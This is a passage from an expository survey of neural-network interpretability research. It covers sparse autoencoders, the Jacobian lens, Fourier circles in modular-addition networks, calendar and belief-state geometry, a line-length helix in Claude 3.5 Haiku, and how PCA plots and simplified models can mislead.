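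In their best-known example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from a feature for Dallas through one for Texas to the answer, Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento, which confirmed the middle step. The researchers reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also describe the replacement network, which does not reproduce the original perfectly.

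### Random networks, practical tasks and repeated runs

Autoencoders capture only part of the activity they describe. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest one were dead, meaning they stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the real activations with their autoencoder's output, the model kept 79% of the benefit the layer had provided. Increasing the number of features to 131,072 raised this to 94.5%.

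Sparse features may reflect the text rather than the model, as Elman's tree of words may have. Thomas Heap and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training sparse autoencoders on the activity of transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with random weights. They used Pythia models of many sizes and automatically scored the features by how well a written description predicted their activity. In many settings, features from random and trained models received similar scores.

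Bricken and colleagues had already run a version of this control. They shuffled their model's weights and found many features for single tokens, such as "file", and others that they could not interpret. The two results are compatible, because a feature that responds only to "file" is easy to describe and so earns a high score even though the model has learned nothing. High average scores are therefore poor evidence of learning. The criticism applies less to the Arabic feature, because its effect on the output also matched its label.

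Sparse features have also been disappointing as tools. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on sparse features with ordinary probes on 113 data sets, including cases with few examples or wrong labels, where good features ought to help. The sparse features gave no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that sparse features did worse than a plain linear probe at detecting harmful requests, and gave research on them a lower priority.

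Kenny Peng and colleagues replied in the same year that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. This is a fair defence, because sparse autoencoders, unlike probes, do not need labelled examples. But the concepts they find are hypotheses that someone still has to test.

Two training runs may not produce the same features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, an open language model, changing only the random starting weights, and only about 30% of the features matched. Bricken and colleagues had reported much better agreement, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 between features from two separately trained models, but only for four features they had chosen by hand. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way of dividing up activation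 space rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Bricken and colleagues had taken no position on whether models are really composed of features. If they are not, a feature can still predict and change behaviour, but counting features does not show how many things a model represents.

### Descriptions in words

Nobody can read millions of feature pages, so researchers use language models to label the features. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude examples of text that activated a feature and asked for an explanation. Claude then used only the explanation to predict the feature's activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for features than for single units. LatentQA (2024) and Activation Oracles (2025) instead train a language model to take in activations directly, without using features, and answer questions about them in sentences. A fluent answer may come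 as much from the describing model's own knowledge as from the activations, so it needs the same causal tests as any other label.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead describe each activation vector with a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step, which turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token, directly to an earlier layer. This works poorly in early layers, which may encode the same information differently. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by measuring how a small change in the earlier layer affects the final one:

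J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

scores = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The average covers the current and all later positions (t′ ≥ t) in 1,000 prompts. The function norm rescales the vector, and the weight matrix W_U then converts it into token scores. Averaging over many prompts identifies words that an activation tends to make the model produce, even if the model does not produce them in the current prompt.

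Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the spider direction didn't work only because it already contained some of the answer "8".

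In another test, they built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, and split it into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when they blocked it from acting through the lens directions. A plot of the directions with the most variance would probably have missed the part that most affected these answers.

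A word can appear in the lens without affecting how the model does the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name a famous author in that language or continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Ablating the ten strongest lens directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but had little effect on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

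Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a small store of information that many brain processes can use. Anthropic invited outside comments on the comparison, including Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

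The case for reading activations with the lens does not depend on that comparison, but it has gaps. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues could not rule out that the lens itself fails there. In a wider test, they made the same swap in prompts that asked different things about a country, month, animal or number, and 76 of 192 swaps gave the intended answer. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers without these directions, or represent them along directions that do not match any single word.

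## 2022 to 2026: geometric plots of language models, checked by intervention

In small networks trained on arithmetic, researchers have found representations of numbers arranged in circles. Plots of such shapes resemble the paths Elman drew through hidden-unit space in 1991, but researchers now often test them by changing the plotted activations and measuring the effect on the output.

### Addition on a circle

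Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the most complete example in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer only on addition modulo 113, which keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number from 0 to 112 had its own input unit, so the input contained no information about the numbers' size or order. The network had four attention heads, which move information from one position in the input to another, and one layer of 512 hidden units.

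The researchers trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but took about 10,000 passes through the training set to get nearly all the other pairs right. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

A plot of one hidden unit's activation over the grid of all pairs showed regular waves. Nanda and colleagues then took the vectors that the network had learned for the 113 numbers and applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong, and the later parts of the network used just five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each frequency k places the numbers around a circle:

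a → (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113

With k = 14, consecutive numbers are about 45° apart. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network adds in three steps:

1. Look up the cosine and sine for a and for b at each frequency.
2. Combine them to get the cosine and sine of the sum:
   cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
   sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), added up over the five frequencies.

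A clock face works the same way with 12 numbers. The 10 is at 300° and the 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates the right answer from some wrong answers. At any one frequency, the right answer scores 1, but at least one wrong answer scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

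The circles alone don't show that the network follows steps 2 and 3. Nanda and colleagues found that the weights from the hidden units to the output depended almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The activity along these directions matched the formulas in step 2, which explained 93% to 98% of its variance. They then changed the network and measured its loss:

| Change to the network | Loss |
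|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 hidden units with simple formulas in one frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability, which would produce a loss of ln 113, or 4.73. With only those directions left in the layer, it did slightly better than it had originally. This is unusually strong evidence, because it shows that the network needs the ten directions and nothing else in the layer. The test covered every pair outside the training set, so no unfamiliar inputs remained on which the explanation might fail.

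The same ablations helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies at different stages of training and found that doing so began to increase errors on the training pairs after about 1,400 passes, so the network was starting to rely on the circles long before it could answer new pairs. Its answers to new pairs improved between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, while weight decay was removing what it had memorised.

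*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a recurrent network. Changing the network's weights confirmed that its accuracy depended on the frequencies.

### Similar circles, different algorithms

A small change to the network can change the calculation but leave the circles in place. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two networks trained to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary transformer. The other had constant attention, so it could only combine the vectors for the two numbers in fixed proportions. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, but the ordinary one used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues called the Clock, while the other used one they called the Pizza.

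The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention makes possible. The Pizza instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On a 12-hour clock face, these pairs all add up to 4:

| Pair | Angles | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 60°, 60° | at 60°, 1 from the centre |
| 1 and 3 | 30°, 90° | at 60°, 0.87 from the centre |
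| 0 and 4 | 0°, 120° | at 60°, 0.5 from the centre |
| 8 and 8 | 240°, 240° | at 240°, 1 from the centre |
| 5 and 11 | 150°, 330° | the centre itself |

The midpoints for each possible answer lie on their own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the pair of opposite "slices" that contains the midpoint. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 0 and 6 have the same midpoint as 5 and 11, but a different sum.

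The two algorithms therefore predict different scores for an answer c:

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

Only the Pizza formula's score depends on how far apart a and b are. For the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues also intervened by keeping only some of the principal components of the number vectors. With one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8%, and it dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles, which are weak at different values of a − b, accuracy rose to 91.4%. The Clock network reached 100% with three circles. Three other circles in the Pizza network's vectors gave only 16.7% accuracy by themselves, so even a clear circle may contribute little to the output.

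Only 34% of the one-layer networks met Zhong and colleagues' strict test for circular number vectors, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves.

Later papers argued that the Clock and the Pizza are more alike than this suggests. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both are approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers. Each group of hidden units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups leave only one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) shows that the Pizza's disc of midpoints is a linear projection of a torus, the ring-shaped surface on which each pair of numbers has its own point.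 It also argues that the networks then turn these shapes into scores in the same way.

These replies make a good case for a shared description, but it is more general and doesn't remove the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured. With only one circle, the Pizza network fails on particular pairs, while the Clock network doesn't.

### Days and months

Language models represent much more than numbers, so finding a circle in one is harder. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched for features that need at least two dimensions. They called a feature irreducible if no rotation could split it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A position on a circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other.

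"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped similar directions learned by sparse autoencoders and plotted the activity in each group with PCA. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. These three groups were among the top 28 of 1,000 on an automatic measure of irreducibility, taking 9th, 15th and 28th place, so finding them did not depend only on browsing through plots.

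To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is":

| Model | Days, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 days and 12 months right, so GPT-2 had the circles but could not do the task.

Researchers trained a probe in Mistral and Llama to find the plane in which the days lie on a circle. They then moved the point for one day to the position of another, and set everything else in the layer at that word to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the output scores almost as much as replacing all the layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day. So two dimensions out of thousands carried nearly all the information about the starting day that these prompts required.

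They also moved the point inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle. In a separate plot, phrases such as "very late on Monday" were shifted slightly towards Tuesday.

These interventions locate the models' representation of the starting day but not the steps that add the number of days to it. The prompts for each task also had the same wording, so the models might use other directions when a question about dates is worded differently. Engels and colleagues could not explain why they had found so few other interpretable multidimensional features.

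### Predicting a shape in advance

A researcher who browses through plots may find an appealing shape by chance. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, instead calculated the shape before looking for it. They trained small transformers on symbols from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces a symbol at each move. An ideal observer would keep a list of probabilities for the current hidden state. This list is called the belief state, and each new symbol x updates it:

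η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Here η is the current belief state, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of producing x and moving from each state to each other state. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In one example, a process repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. At first, the observer gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the next symbol will be the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If another 1 follows, the observer knows that a 0 comes next.

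When a process has three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle. For one such process, Mess3, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find a plane in the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream that matched the predicted points. The activations projected onto this plane reproduced the fractal.

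Regression can force data into a desired shape, as Bullinaria's random groups showed. To check for this, Shai and colleagues shuffled the belief states among the inputs and repeated the fit, and all the points collapsed towards the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the plane to 20% of the data, the fractal still appeared in the other 80%.

Shai and colleagues also used a stream of two random bits followed by their exclusive-or, as Elman had in 1990. In this stream, different belief states can lead to the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the fitted points matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). This comparison is biased towards the belief states, because they had fitted the points to those states. They had to combine activations from all the layers to get the match.

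Shai and colleagues said they had not tested whether the transformers used this geometry to update their predictions. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports such a test in Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model given the sequences in its prompt. Replacing the belief state in the model's activations generally moved its predictions towards those implied by the new one, whereas substituting a random belief state did not cause this shift.

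Finding these shapes in ordinary text is harder. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering had some success in all eight groups of features that qualified for the test, but control groups scored about as well as most of them. Only one group's geometry also had a significant advantage at prediction. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence for a shape unless it works better than the same intervention on a control.

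### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed example of a curved representation in ordinary text comes from a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025) studies how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens instead of characters, so its input does not directly show how long a line is. In one prompt, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so it does not fit and the model has to predict a line break.

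Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for every character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. The averages formed a smooth, twisted curve that looked like a helix in the first three components. Ten sparse features followed the same curve, each active for its own range of counts.

The model stores the count along a curve, even though a linear probe predicted it very well (R² = 0.985). On a straight line, 150 clearly separated points would need some very long vectors. A curve keeps the lengths similar, and the model can also rotate it. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width. The two curves then match when the count is slightly below the width, so these heads respond as the line fills up.

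One such head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together covered the whole range. Near its end, the model represented the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary could separate words that fit on the line from words that did not. On real text, this boundary identified line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Some errors arose because the model had mispredicted the next word.

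Gurnee and colleagues tested the first curve in two ways. Removing the directions it occupies had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. For the "aluminum" prompt, they replaced the average activity for 42 characters with the average for other counts, and doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Only the replacement can show that the model uses the curve as a count, but they tried it on a single prompt, while the removal test covered many texts.

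*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a useful check on how much the helix explains. One copy of a model learned to break lines, while another learned to match an idealised helix:

| Training | Fit to the helix (R²) | Line-breaking error, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaking | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Matching the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Matching the helix improved line breaking compared with the original model, so the shape is relevant to the task. But the copy that matched the helix more closely made larger errors, so a closer match doesn't guarantee more accurate counting.

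### Steering along a curve

If a model stores a quantity along a curve, moving its activations in a straight line may give them values they don't normally take. On the circle of days, Monday and Thursday are 154° apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is 0.22 of the radius from the centre, far from the point for any day, whereas the path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

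*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering a model's activations along the curve with steering them along straight lines. Following the curve moved the model's output probabilities through a natural sequence, while straight lines produced unnatural outputs. The researchers also searched for activations that would produce the desired outputs, and the resulting path followed the curve. This is better evidence than the steering results alone, because the search could have found another path. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for steering along a curve when a model estimates the mean and spread of a distribution.

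### Waves from random data

PCA can draw a neat curve from data with no meaningful structure. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows this for a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction. If the walk has n steps, its position along component k at step t is approximately

√(2λ_k/n) · cos(πkt/n)

where λ_k is the component's eigenvalue. Leaving aside their sizes, the first two components are x = cos s and y = cos 2s. Since cos 2s = 2 cos² s − 1, a plot of one against the other is a parabola. The third component adds a twist. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions followed these curves closely.

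Smooth data can produce waves for a related reason. If the similarity between two items depends only on how far apart they are in a repeating sequence, the principal components are sines and cosines. Days of the week could form a circle just because texts use neighbouring days in similar ways. That would explain how GPT-2 can represent the days in a circle without being able to count them.

Gurnee and colleagues make a similar argument about the ripples in their curve. They simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each attracting its neighbours and repelling all the others, and the points settled into a rippled curve. Almost any ordered quantity whose neighbouring values overlap would be expected to produce such a shape, so the shape is weak evidence about line breaking. The main evidence comes from the interventions and the rotating attention heads.

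This objection applies much less to the modular-addition circles. Smoothness would produce the slowest waves first, at frequencies 1, 2 and 3, but the lowest frequency the network used was 14. Nanda and colleagues also found the circles with a Fourier transform instead of PCA.

In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording warn neuroscientists that PCA optimises a statistical property of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) is similarly cautious about its own plots of training, treating their turning points as meaningful only because they match changes in the model's error on unfamiliar data.

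### Simplified models and new data

Even a plot that passes a causal test may describe the network accurately only on familiar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using a two-layer transformer that predicted closing brackets. The brackets came in 20 kinds and were nested up to ten deep in training. To predict a closing bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

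An attention head finds the opening bracket that matches a closing one by comparing a query vector for the current position with a key vector for each earlier position. When Friedman and colleagues plotted these vectors, they were neatly arranged by nesting depth. They then built the simplified network that the plot implies by projecting the vectors onto a few directions and running the rest of the network as usual.

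With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions often differed from the original's. The main directions captured broad properties, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but missed finer distinctions that the network needed for new patterns.

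Another simplification made the second layer's attention head attend to a single position. The simplified network matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting. A simplified network can therefore make the original look worse or better than it is.

Friedman and colleagues found the same problem in larger networks trained on Java code. Simplifying the attention heads changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was largest for a head that helped to repeat earlier words. After simplification, the network's predictions matched the original's on 75% of repeated words in Java but on as few as 61% in other languages. More deeply nested Java code caused no noticeable gap, so unfamiliar data doesn't always expose the problem.

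Friedman and colleagues say that using more varied data to choose the directions might help in some cases, but that a feature can matter and still account for little variance, even in varied data.

### How training affects variance

The made-up network showed that a unit can have most of the variance and still be irrelevant to the output. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that training can also cause a mismatch between a feature's variance and its importance. They trained networks to output two features of the input, one easy to compute and one hard. Both mattered equally to the output, but the easy feature accounted for more of the hidden layer's variance.

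In one network, keeping two principal components preserved perfect accuracy on the easy feature but left the hard one at chance. The hard feature needed at least four components, so a two-dimensional plot of this network would not have shown it.

Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, attribute much of the difference to learning order, since networks tend to learn simple features first and features learned early tend to take up more variance. When they trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Another factor is that a simple weighted sum has essentially one natural representation, while a more complex feature can have several. For exclusive-or, one hidden unit could signal that at least one input is on and another that both are, or one could signal that only the first is on and the other that only the second is. How common a feature is in the training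 data also affects its share of the variance.

Studies that choose directions by variance can miss some that the model uses. To test curves for quantities such as temperature and age in Llama 3.1 8B, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) keeps enough components to explain 90% of the variance and then moves the activations along them. If the output changes to match, the model uses those components, but it may also use something in the remaining 10%.

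Removing the rest of the activity is a better test of whether a plot has left out anything important. Nanda and colleagues did this by keeping only ten directions, and Engels and colleagues did it by averaging away everything outside the circle. The bias Lampinen and colleagues found therefore doesn't undermine those two results, although the second applies only to questions with the same wording.
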